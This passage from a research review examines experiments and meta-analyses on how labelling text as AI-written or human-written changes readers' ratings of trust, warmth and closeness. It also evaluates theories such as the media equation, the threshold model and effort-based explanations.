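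The two analyses disagree about how the label's effect depends on who actually wrote the text. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when humans had written the article. Wang and Huang found no overall effect on a broader measure, evaluations of the news, but found a penalty when a machine had written it. The conflict might be due to the different measures, other differences between the studies, or chance. Kim and colleagues tested three possible influences on the penalty, and only actual authorship was significant. Even if none of the three affected the penalty, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result.

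Studies of machine-written articles may also have used different topics from studies of human-written ones. Readers might accept automation more easily for football results than for politics, and Wang and Huang found a stronger effect for socio-political news than for environmental news. Crossed experiments avoid this problem, and those on health information and personal replies found about the same label effect for machine-written and human-written text.

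Liçenji and Hoxha (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion from 47 studies of AI in journalism. They report no consistent AI penalty, and most of the results they could extract showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to humans. But they did not pool the effects, and mostly null results are compatible with the small average penalty. If the true effect were d = 0.2 and every study had 100 people per group, only about 29% of the studies would find a significant difference.

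Liçenji and Hoxha also found that readers seemed more sceptical when a disclosure implied full automation and did not mention human oversight. This agrees with the experiment by Altay and Gilardi, in which the penalty disappeared when the label's definition gave a journalist the main role.

### Partners people interact with

Readers of news don't interact with its author. An earlier paper, *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015), pooled experiments in which people interacted with virtual characters. The characters had more social influence when participants believed a person controlled them ("avatars") than when participants believed a computer did ("agents").

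Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, criticise that kind of average because it lumps together perceptions, emotions, task performance and bodily reactions. They pooled 468 effects from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 and analysed 23 kinds of response separately. Every study matched the performance of the human and artificial partners. The artificial partners ranged from robots to chatbots, and in some studies a hidden person operated them.

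People found artificial partners less likeable, less competent and less socially present than human ones. They were also less generous to artificial partners, for example sharing less money with them in economic games. The pooled studies showed no significant difference in trust, self-disclosure, satisfaction with the interaction or perceived relational qualities such as rapport and empathy.

In Bayesian tests, Zhou and colleagues found strong support for no difference in self-disclosure or in behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner when the outcome was uncertain. The evidence was ambiguous for trust reported in questionnaires, so the abstract overstates the evidence for that measure when it describes trust as "generally comparable".

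Part of the difference in liking comes from appearance. Artificial partners were moderately less likeable than human ones when the two looked different, but not significantly less likeable when they looked the same. The comparison with matched appearance better isolates the label's effect because the partners differ in fewer other ways. The label could still slightly reduce liking, as Szczuka and colleagues found for identical answers in a dating profile.

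The average effect on rapport and empathy was near zero, although people in some experiments felt less understood by a supposed AI. The effects varied a lot between studies, so the average can include settings with a clear penalty for the AI and others with an advantage. The pooled studies also cover games, lessons and customer service, where people may have less need to feel understood than when they describe a painful experience.

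### Why −0.21 and 0.55 cannot be subtracted

Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analytic estimate by Ong and colleagues that people rate short empathic replies from AI higher than those from humans by an average of d = 0.55. This does not necessarily mean that AI replies labelled as AI would still lead by 0.34, the difference left after subtracting the 0.21 penalty.

The two averages measure different effects. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies the review by Ong and colleagues, treats who wrote a reply and how it was labelled as separate questions. Shi and colleagues warn that in most of the studies behind the 0.55, participants didn't know who had written the replies. The 0.55 therefore mainly reflects the content of the replies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching* article on AI empathy,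 researchers most commonly collected replies to descriptions of people in need of support and had a separate group rate the replies.

The figure from Zehnle and colleagues combines studies in which different people judged different kinds of AI on different scales, mostly for tasks unrelated to comfort. The unit, d, also differs in practice, because the same half-point drop gives a larger d in a study where ratings varied less.

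Adding the effect of a label to the effect of authorship can wrongly predict how readers will rate news. In the meta-analysis by Graefe and Bohlken, readers rated the quality of articles higher when they had a human label. They also rated human-written articles higher when no article had a label. Adding these effects predicts a large advantage for human-written news under truthful labels, but in the pooled studies with truthful labels, readers rated automated news higher. Each average came from a different set of studies, with different articles and readers, so the effects did not have to add up.

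Subtracting one effect from another makes sense only within a single experiment, where the texts, participants and questions stay the same. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, for example, truthfully labelled AI and human replies scored nearly the same, which is less favourable to AI than a lead of 0.34.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) attributes the advantage of AI text to how people judge the response, and the penalty for the AI label to how they judge its source. This explains how both can be true, but the two judgements are not fully separate. In several experiments, participants also rated the text itself lower when it was labelled as AI, including the accuracy of a personal reply and the quality of dating advice.

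### Results that never reach a journal

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others, usually the significant ones. It can make a pooled average too large. Suppose the true label effect is d = 0.2 and each experiment has 50 people per group. An observed effect must then be about 0.4 or more to be significant. If journals published only significant results, the published effects would average about 0.5, more than twice the true effect.

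Researchers often look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. The check is less informative when true effects vary as much as they do here. Small studies might use live conversations or robots, for example, and find larger effects for that reason.

Publication bias in AI research could work in either direction. Journals might favor evidence that people irrationally reject machines, which would exaggerate the penalty in consumer studies. They might also favor evidence that a chatbot seems kinder than a doctor, which would exaggerate the 0.55 advantage in studies of empathy.

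Publication bias probably did not create the whole label effect. Rubin and colleagues preregistered their first five experiments, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The creative-writing experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans were large enough to detect small effects, so their results could reach significance without chance inflating the effect.

### Has the penalty really shrunk?

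The averages from Zehnle and colleagues look more like a single drop in the penalty for AI than the steady decline they describe. The penalty was between −0.33 and −0.47 in all three periods before 2020 and then fell to −0.12. For judgements, the average since 2020 is 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.16, so a small penalty may remain. The penalty for feelings was smaller but still significant. For behaviour, the change from −0.32 to −0.19 is well within the margin of error.

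People may have become more comfortable with AI as they used it more. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust less among people with positive views of AI, so the average penalty would shrink if more people came to hold such views. Growing respect for AI's abilities is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the penalty for feelings fell at least as much as the penalty for judgements (by 0.43, compared with 0.33).

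The studies changed as well as the participants. Researchers may have moved from comparisons with experts to comparisons with ordinary people, or from robots to software. The published averages give a rough upper limit on how much of the 0.30 drop since 2015–2019 these shifts could explain. If all 83 comparisons with non-experts dated from 2020 or later, they would make up 28% of the 300 recent effects. They averaged 0.28 higher than comparisons with experts, so they would account for about 0.08 of the drop. Robots had by far the worst average (−0.83) but contributed only 13 effects. Even if all 13 came from 2015–2019, their absence later would explain about another 0.08.

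Roughly half of the drop remains, but other changes could account for it. The average penalty was −0.12 in operations and management, −0.45 in law and public safety, and −0.80 in transport, so a shift in research towards business topics would make people look more accepting. Better AI could have the same effect if later participants were judging systems that worked well. Publication bias may also have changed, because studies that found no dislike of algorithms became more interesting to publish once many papers had reported it.

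Repeating the same experiment avoids most of these problems. Zhao's replication of the first study by Rubin and colleagues found no sign of a decline, but it was small and the two studies were close together in time. A better test would use the same texts, labels and questions every few years, with new participants from the same population. Any change in the label effect would then come from changes in the participants, including what they had learned about AI in the meantime.

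## Why an AI label may matter little

The average label effect is small, and some experiments find none. Several theories predict a small or absent effect because they hold that people respond mainly to how a partner communicates and much less to what they know about the partner. The theories differ on whether people do this without thinking or while fully aware that the partner is a machine.

### Politeness to a computer

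According to the media equation, people respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, explain this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so human brains developed quick social responses and no way to turn them off for machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, likewise argue that people "mindlessly" apply social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes.

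To test the idea, Reeves and Nass took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and ran the experiment again. One finding concerned politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. The computer version had four steps:

1. Each of 22 experienced computer users sat at a machine that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date.
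2. The machine gave them a test, marked it and displayed a message praising its own performance.
3. Half the participants then evaluated the machine on the same computer. The other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.
4. Both groups rated how well 22 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent", described the session.

Participants who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, which Reeves and Nass take as a sign that the participants were being polite instead of honest. In a second experiment, people were also less favourable on a paper questionnaire than on the computer that had taught them. In a third, the computer spoke instead of displaying text, and the effect was no stronger.

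All the participants said they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was unconscious.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Almost 30 years later, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts, and found no sign of politeness. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", another name for this line of research.) Ratings averaged 5.7 whether people gave them on the same computer or on another one. In the original study, they averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one.

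With roughly ten people per group, the original t statistic implies an effect of about d = 1.6. The replication's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out an effect close to the original but not a small one.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat only new kinds of technology as social, and do so less as they get used to them. The earlier studies cited as support don't test this explanation well, because it is unclear which technologies count as new. For example, Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar and a talking navigation system from 2005 as new. A better test would compare new and familiar machines in one experiment.

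Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected. Participants may have been polite on the second computer too, in case the first one could access their answers. The averages fit this, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group in the original study. But the two studies used different people in different countries, so their absolute scores are hard to compare. A paper questionnaire would have helped, because people wouldn't expect the first computer to have access to answers written on paper, but Heyselaar left out that condition.

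Tests with other machines have had mixed results. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported the politeness experiments. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted them for robots, but the data did not support their hypotheses. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) did find the effect, using an animated character called Max. People rated Max more favourably when Max itself asked for the rating than when they filled in a paper form.

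*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people should still respond socially to chatbots despite Heyselaar's result, because politeness is only one social rule and LLMs use language far better than a 1990s tutoring program did. Some evidence supports this. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 people who knew they were dealing with an artificial system. They report that people affiliated with an LLM that shared their traits, as people do with each other. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, chatbots that wrote in a more human style still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

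### Social responses can still be weaker responses

Even if people are polite to computers, they may be more polite to humans. The politeness experiment can't test this, because every participant had a computer as a tutor. To compare the two, Reeves and Nass would have needed a third group who believed that a person in another room was writing the text.

The media equation has a weak version, in which people apply social rules to machines, and a strong version, in which they apply them equally to machines and humans. Only the strong version predicts that a label will make no difference. Nass and Moon came close to it when they wrote that, with a few exceptions, people had not responded more socially in "human" conditions than in "computer" ones. But they also noted that direct comparisons were lacking.

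Reeves and Nass allow for exceptions. They say that people can treat a machine as a mere tool if they think about it, but that this takes effort and is hard to keep up when they are tired or distracted. They also write that people respond automatically "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled". A prominent AI label could be such a warning, so a label effect wouldn't refute their theory. These exceptions make the theory more plausible but harder to test, because it can explain both a null result and a penalty.

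In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) interviewed 40 students for a pretend job, using the same distorted voice recording for everyone. They told half the students that the voice belonged to a person and half that it came from an intelligent computer program. Students smiled on 13% of the questions when they believed the interviewer was human and on 8% when they believed it was a computer. They also filled silences more often with the supposed human (47% against 28%). The two groups' impressions of the interviewer did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to detect most such differences.

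These results are a problem for the strong version, because people rarely plan their smiles, and the theory predicts that unplanned responses will be the same under either label. But Aharoni and Fridlund analysed only two of the 15 behaviours they started with, and dropped eight for low statistical power. If they calculated power from their own results, as researchers often do, it would be low for the behaviours that showed no significant effect, so dropping those would make the label seem more influential than it was.

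### Cues that compensate for knowing it is a machine

The threshold model, which the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues developed in research on virtual reality, predicts when knowing that a partner is a machine should matter. According to *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010), a character influences people socially once their belief that it has a mind and the realism of its communication are, in combination, high enough. An avatar, which users believe a person controls, needs little realism to pass this threshold, while a computer-controlled agent needs a great deal.

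How much realism an agent needs also depends on the type of response and the situation. For automatic reactions, such as flinching from a virtual punch, it makes no difference who controls the character. For deliberate responses, an agent needs more realism when the situation matters more to the person. Blascovich and Beall's examples are falling in love, which matters a lot, and chatting about the weather, which matters little.

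The model therefore predicts that the AI label will do more harm to a clumsy partner than to a convincing one, especially when the stakes are high. Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the first part of this prediction with 83 people in Los Angeles. An animated woman asked each of them three increasingly personal questions, ending with the biggest disappointment of their life. The researchers told half of the participants that she copied the movements of another participant and the other half that she was a computer program, although she was a program in both cases. She nodded while half of each group spoke and only stared at the other half.

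People said almost twice as much when she nodded (226 words against 119). The label significantly affected only one of the 20 outcomes in the main analysis, as many as chance alone would predict. Participants felt more scared or ashamed when they thought she was a program. The researchers found no interaction between the label and the nodding, which counts against the threshold model and is closer to what Nass and Moon would expect.

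But the paper's title, "It doesn't matter what you are!", claims more than the experiment could show. With about 40 people per label, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a label effect only if that effect was at least d = 0.6, which is larger than most of the effects in recent experiments. It had the same chance of detecting the interaction only if the label effects with and without nodding differed by about 1.25 standard deviations. The supposed human also had instructions not to reply to anything participants said, so they had little to gain from believing she was human.

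Applying the model to chatbots means counting fluent, relevant replies as realism, although Blascovich and Beall were thinking mainly of movement. It also means treating realism as separate from the label, which may not be possible. In the dating-profile study, the AI label made identical answers seem less lifelike, so it reduced the realism that is supposed to compensate for it. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* similarly argues that disclosing that a health adviser is an AI leaves its social cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

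### Responding while knowing what it is

Other accounts assume that people think about the machine. Van der Goot and Etzrodt (2023), in *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research*, contrast the media equation with media evocation, the idea that a talking machine makes people reflect on what counts as a person, a thing or something in between. Someone might decide that a chatbot understands them in some sense even though it has no feelings, and respond to it accordingly. Van der Goot and Etzrodt want researchers to ask how people classify a machine and use the answers to explain people's responses to it.

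Willing suspension of disbelief is an older idea, which the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge applied to the theatre. The audience knows that nobody on stage is dying but is moved anyway, because it has agreed to go along with the story. In the same way, someone could enjoy a warm exchange with a chatbot without believing that anyone is behind it. Szczuka and colleagues suggest that people become absorbed in AI-generated exchanges they find compelling.

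Reeves and Nass rejected this explanation for their own results because none of their participants said they had been pretending. People who willingly pretend should know that they are doing so, whereas people can be polite out of habit without noticing. Reeves and Nass could therefore consistently rely on what participants reported about pretending while disbelieving the same participants when they denied being polite. This argument counts against deliberate pretence, but it doesn't rule out that readers become absorbed and stop thinking about who wrote the text.

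The objection may also apply less to companion apps than to a tutoring program. A Replika user who wants company has a reason to pretend that the app has feelings, while a student gains little from pretending that a tutoring program does.

### What the accounts predict

The table gives each account's most natural predictions. None of the accounts deals directly with whether people see the label before or after the text, so the last column is an inference.

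| Account | Ratings of humanness | Closeness | Timing of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation (strong version) | Lower with the AI label, because the question makes people think | About the same, if people answer from their automatic response | Little effect before the text, perhaps more after it if people stop to reconsider |
| Threshold model | Lower | About the same only if the partner is very convincing, especially when the stakes are high | More effect before the text, because afterwards people have already responded as if to a human |
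| Media evocation | Varied, because people reach different conclusions about what an AI is | Depends on each person's conclusion | Some effect either way, with more rethinking after the text |
| Willing suspension of disbelief | Lower, because people know the partner is artificial | About the same if the text is absorbing | Little effect before the text and more after it, because nobody asked people to agree to a fiction |

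The timing of disclosure could therefore help to distinguish the threshold model from suspension of disbelief. The nearest evidence comes from the sales calls studied by Luo and colleagues, where late disclosure reduced sales less than early disclosure. That fits the threshold model better, although those customers could also judge the offer, and a purchase is very different from closeness. To test closeness, researchers could give participants the same AI-written answers and tell a random half before reading, and the other half afterwards, that an AI wrote them. Matching groups would be told at the same points that a human wrote them.

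### Less lifelike but not significantly less close

In the dating-profile study, participants rated the supposed AI as less lifelike than the supposed human but did not rate it significantly lower on closeness. Szczuka and colleagues connect this result with the media equation, media evocation and suspension of disbelief. It could also fit the threshold model if ChatGPT's answers were convincing enough, so it doesn't show which of the four accounts is right.

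It is also unclear how much the label's effects on the two ratings differed. The AI label lowered lifelikeness by d = 0.31 and closeness by d = 0.16, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance unless people who rated one highly nearly always rated the other highly too. There is better evidence that the label affected how conscious the match seemed more than it affected closeness, since that rating fell by d = 0.55, clearly more than closeness did.

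Even this difference may have a simple cause. If researchers tell people that their match is an AI and then ask whether it seems conscious, people can answer from the label without thinking about the text. The closeness question shows pairs of overlapping circles, and the label doesn't suggest an answer. The effect on humanness should therefore be larger whichever account is correct.

Media evocation predicts that ratings will vary more under the AI label if an AI makes people reflect and they reach different conclusions. In the dating study, the spread was about the same under both labels, with standard deviations of 1.63 (AI) and 1.55 (human) for closeness, and 1.33 (AI) and 1.41 (human) for lifelikeness. This is a weak test because people can reflect and still agree. Interviews would better show whether participants were thinking about what the match was.

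The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues is stronger evidence against the strong version of the media equation, because the AI label significantly lowered closeness. Participants might have rated their closeness by what they thought they ought to feel towards a machine, since a rating scale gives them time to consider it. But they also wrote shorter answers to the supposed AI, and people are less likely to plan how much they write. Still, they came to feel closer over time to a partner they believed was an AI, which agrees with the weak version.

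### Forgetting or doubting the label

A simpler explanation for small label effects is that many participants forgot the label or didn't believe it. A small effect is evidence that people don't care whether their partner is an AI only if participants remembered and believed the label.

People who believe the opposite of what they were told weaken the measured effect because they respond like members of the other group. Suppose the true effect of believing a partner is human is 0.4 points. If 20% of the human-label group think they have an AI and 10% of the AI-label group think they have a human, the measured effect is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.28 points.

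Excluding people who misidentify their partner doesn't fully solve the problem, because some who forgot the label will guess correctly. In the dating study, 35% of recruits gave the wrong answer. If all of them were guessing between two options, about another 35% guessed right and passed the check. More than half of those who passed would then not have known which label they had seen, and the label effect among those who did know could be about twice the reported one. This is the extreme case, since many of those who failed probably had a definite but mistaken belief, perhaps because the answers read like ChatGPT's. The differences in humanness ratings also show that at least some of the people who remained noticed the label.

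Forgetting is a less likely explanation in experiments where nearly everyone accepted the label, such as the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Even if every participant who doubted the label had believed the opposite, the measured effect would have been about 84% of the true one, so disbelief can't have hidden a large effect.

Repeating the label on every page would reduce forgetting, but a larger effect would not show whether forgetting or the media equation is the right explanation, since Reeves and Nass also expect a strong enough warning to work. Distracting some participants might show which is right. Researchers could first make sure that everyone understood and believed the label, then have a random half keep a long number in mind while they read and rated the partner. If Reeves and Nass are right that treating a machine as a machine takes effort, the AI label should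 lower closeness less among the distracted people, even though they can still say correctly what their partner was.

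## Why an AI label may lower ratings

People rate most messages somewhat lower when they believe an AI wrote them, and researchers have proposed several reasons. Readers may think that a machine can't care about them, that its reply took no effort, that words written with its help reveal little about the sender, or that using AI is improper. The label may also remind them of a general belief about machines. Few experiments test these explanations against each other, so most of the evidence comes from which ratings fall and when.

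### Sympathy without feeling

"I'm so sorry this happened to you" partly describes how the speaker feels, so someone who thinks the speaker has no feelings has reason to consider it empty, however well it reads. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that AI lacks what matters most in empathy because it can't know what it is like to be human.

*In praise of empathic AI* argues the opposite, that expressions of empathy from an AI can leave people feeling understood and cared for. Both views could be right, since an AI's sympathy may comfort people, but less than a person's would. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people how heard they felt.

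If people rate AI lower because it can't feel, the label should lower ratings of sympathy more than ratings of information. In the best test so far, an experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered for replies that expressed shared feeling or care but hardly at all for those that expressed understanding. This explanation can't account for every lower rating, though, because readers also gave lower ratings to AI-labelled headlines and exam questions, which don't need an author with feelings.

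A more direct test would change whether participants believe AI has feelings. Researchers could have some participants read an article arguing that AI systems may have feelings and others read one arguing that they don't, then show everyone the same sympathetic reply labelled AI. If believing that AI lacks feelings lowers ratings, the first group should rate the reply higher.

### Effort as a sign of concern

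Perry also argues that an AI gives up nothing by responding, so its response doesn't show that the recipient is especially important. A chatbot can answer everyone who writes to it, whereas a person who spends ten minutes on a reply can't spend that time on something else.

If an AI label lowers ratings because it suggests missing effort, getting help from another person should look bad too. Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, asked 114 Americans about 25 things a close friend might do for them, such as writing a birthday card or recommending a film. Participants rated how inappropriate it would be for the friend to get help from an AI system or from people in an online community. The average ratings were 4.02 out of 7 for AI and 3.78 for people, and activities that seemed inappropriate with one kind of help usually seemed inappropriate with the other (r = 0.81). Participants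 objected more to both kinds of help when they thought sincere effort was important for the activity.

The small extra objection to AI is probably not due to chance. It was largest for supportive messages in a time of need (5.34 against 4.53), where a belief that AI can't care should matter most, but that gap is uncertain because only 10 to 16 people rated each activity. The same people answered both questions one after the other, which may have exaggerated the similarity between the two kinds of help.

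Some participants were willing to wait for a human who would only read their story, which fits the effort explanation because reading takes time. The ratings from Wenger and colleagues fit it less well. Their participants knew which replies came from AI and still rated those replies higher for effort, so an AI label doesn't always make a detailed reply seem effortless.

Researchers could test whether effort explains the lower ratings by telling participants that a human writer had either spent 20 minutes on a reply or pasted in a standard answer. If it does, the pasted reply should score about as low as one labelled AI.

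### Words that reveal less about the sender

People often judge a sender's character from a message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that a message written with AI help is weaker evidence of character, because people expect a warm person to find kind words easily and a cold person to find unkind ones easily. An AI label should therefore make someone who apologises seem less warm, but someone who blames others seem less cold.

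In their first study, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a short message that either apologised or blamed the participant. GPT-4 wrote both messages. Half the participants saw a note at the end disclosing that AI had helped write parts of the message.

Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate this way, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two answers into a score:

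evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. Without the note, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With the note, both averaged 0.50. The change was significant for the apology (p < 0.001) but not for the blame (p = 0.21).

The preregistered second study added messages in which John thanked the participant or took the credit himself. This time 280 people used a seven-point scale to rate how warm John seemed.

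| John's message | No label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | 0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | 0.14 |

The label made John seem much less warm when he thanked or apologised (d ≈ 0.9 and 1.3). The two small rises in warmth for unkind messages could easily be due to chance. Without the label, John seemed 1.63 points warmer on average after a kind message than after an unkind one. With it, the difference was 0.49 points, so the label reduced the effect of his choice of message on how warm he seemed by about 70%.

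This is good evidence that the AI label doesn't simply make people like a sender less, but weaker evidence that it softens a bad impression. Even without a label, the boast and the blame left John close to the middle of the scale, so the label had little room to make him seem warmer. If people would have rated John about 4.3 before reading any message, all four averages could be explained by readers treating a labeled message as weaker evidence of what he is like. If they would have rated him 5, the label must also have made him seem colder in some other way, because he scored only about 4.75 after a kind message with the label. A group that rated John without reading a message would show which is true.

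The AI label lowered John's perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 on average, with no significant difference between messages, which doesn't fit the pattern.

Khadpe and colleagues also asked the 139 people who saw the label why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they counted, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, 30 that the topic was sensitive, 22 that he wanted to save time, 11 that he was lazy and 9 that he didn't care about the other person. Fewer than a quarter of the reasons were about saving time or effort, which counts against effort as the main explanation here. But participants gave their reasons after rating John, and they may have been making polite excuses for a friend.

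John was a person who used AI, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot that writes in its own name. For a chatbot, this explanation is hard to tell apart from the belief that AI can't care. If a chatbot would write the same warm words to anyone, those words are poor evidence that it cares about a particular reader.

### Breaking the expectation of human work

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found in every one that disclosing AI use in one's work reduced trust, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed it.

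*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) attributes the loss of trust to people still expecting human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked its output. Similar explanations did remove the penalty in Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments, perhaps because readers there were judging a text, while participants in the Arizona study were judging a person.

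In a follow-up study in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divided legitimacy into three judgements: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job and whether they are authentic. They showed 94 people a letter in which a managing director dismissed a warehouse worker. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less (d = 0.46, p = 0.03). In their statistical model, using AI made the director's methods seem less typical. This was associated with lower ratings for commitment and authenticity, which were in turn associated with lower trust.

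They measured the three judgements but did not vary them, and acknowledge that the order is uncertain. Their idea of commitment also includes effort, so the model partly restates the effort explanation.

Because the director's letter was a dismissal, this result can be compared with the study of John's messages. A dismissal is bad news, so if the AI label had only weakened the letter as evidence of the director's character, it should not have made him look worse. Trust in him still fell, but one of the trust questions was whether participants would give him a task that was critical to them, which depends on competence as well as warmth. AI use lowered John's perceived competence whatever he wrote, so the two results may be consistent.

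Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start protected the institution's credibility, but it made the message less credible and people remembered 17% less of it. Revealing AI use afterwards damaged trust in the source. Concealment is a reason to distrust someone whatever they were hiding, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI use itself seems illegitimate.

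If AI use lowers trust because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, as Schilke and Reimann expect. Researchers could test this now by telling a random half of participants that most managers at the company draft their letters with AI.

### General beliefs about machines

Another possibility is that readers react to the label without thinking about the message. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that cues on a screen trigger heuristics, mental shortcuts people use to judge what they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this would work with AI labels. The label brings to mind a belief people already hold about machines, and they apply it before they examine the material.

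According to the machine heuristic, people assume that machines are objective and precise, so an AI label could raise trust in a calculation or a factual answer. But people may also think of machines as artificial. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers on automated news have used both beliefs, artificiality to explain lower credibility and objectivity to explain findings of no difference. Because this explanation can fit either result, it is useful only if it specifies in advance which belief a task will trigger.

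Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better, may help predict when an AI label lowers ratings. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, cite work by Castelo and colleagues suggesting that people prefer humans for subjective tasks, such as composing a song. If so, an AI label should lower ratings most for personal or creative messages and might raise them for factual ones.

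The evidence fits only the first half of that prediction well. The label does tend to affect ratings more when the communication is about feelings than when it is about facts, but it also lowered trust in health information. In Ballot and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people even considered a supposed AI less neutral than a supposed human. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found machine-written news more credible when it interpreted events than when it briefly reported them, although interpretation is the more subjective task.

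### What readers look at

If readers use the label as a shortcut, they should pay attention to it and perhaps read the text less closely. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, recorded the eye movements of 40 people who read and rated health answers under true and false labels. The trust scores match those in the lab study by Sun, Ma and colleagues to two decimal places, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same experiment rather than a second confirmation of the label effect. In the paper's text, the label effect is 0.39 and the effect of the actual source is smaller, but the paper's table repeats the lab study's estimates, in which the source had the larger effect. The average scores agree with the table.

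Participants' eyes paused more often on the label when it was "human" and more often on the answer when the label was "AI" (p < 0.05 for both). Sun and colleagues conclude that people use a human label as a shortcut to trust, but examine the content more closely when the label is "AI".

Eye movements don't show why people looked at something. People may look at a label again because they rely on it or because they doubt it, and many of the "human" labels were false. Extra looks at an answer could mean that people were checking it carefully or that they found it hard to follow. If the AI label had led to more careful checking, participants should have distinguished more sharply between AI-written and human-written answers, but the AI-written answers scored higher by about the same amount under both labels.

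Some of the change in gaze may come from the presence of any label rather than from beliefs about AI. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces with a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label or no label. People's gaze paused more often, but for less time, on faces with either label than on faces without one. The health experiment had no unlabelled answers for its human readers, so it can't show whether the AI label, the human label or both changed how they read.

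The gaze data also do not show that attention caused the difference in trust. If people use the label as a shortcut instead of reading the text, it should affect their ratings less when they see it only after they have finished reading.

Sun and colleagues also asked eight language models to rate health answers, and all of them scored the same text higher when it was labeled human. This suggests that associations learned from human writing can be enough to produce a label effect, though people's ratings may fall for a different reason.

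### Is it an AI penalty or a human premium?

Most of these explanations concern what AI lacks, which suggests that an AI label lowers ratings compared with no label. Zhang and Gosline concluded instead that a human label raises ratings and an AI label doesn't change them. They had ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers from a large consulting firm write advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one encouraging recycling. The writers and ChatGPT-4 also each produced versions after seeing the other's text.

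The 1,203 participants each rated ten texts, all produced in the same way. Some read nothing about the authors, some learned that humans, AI or both might have written the texts, and some learned exactly who had. The table shows average satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The last column is calculated from the reported changes.

| Text | Authors not mentioned | Possible authors named | Actual author named |
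|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.93 | 4.80 | 5.02 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 5.29 | 5.12 | 5.24 |

Naming the human expert raised satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with not mentioning authors (p = 0.003) and raised the amount people would pay by about 20%. Naming ChatGPT lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.35). Naming both a human and an AI made no significant difference, regardless of which made the final decision.

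The evidence for a human premium is weaker than those p-values suggest. The reported statistics seem to treat each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Some people give high marks to everything, so the real margin of error is larger, and a rise of 0.09 could be due to chance. A rise of 0.09 and a fall of 0.05 are also too close in size to support the claim that only one label matters.

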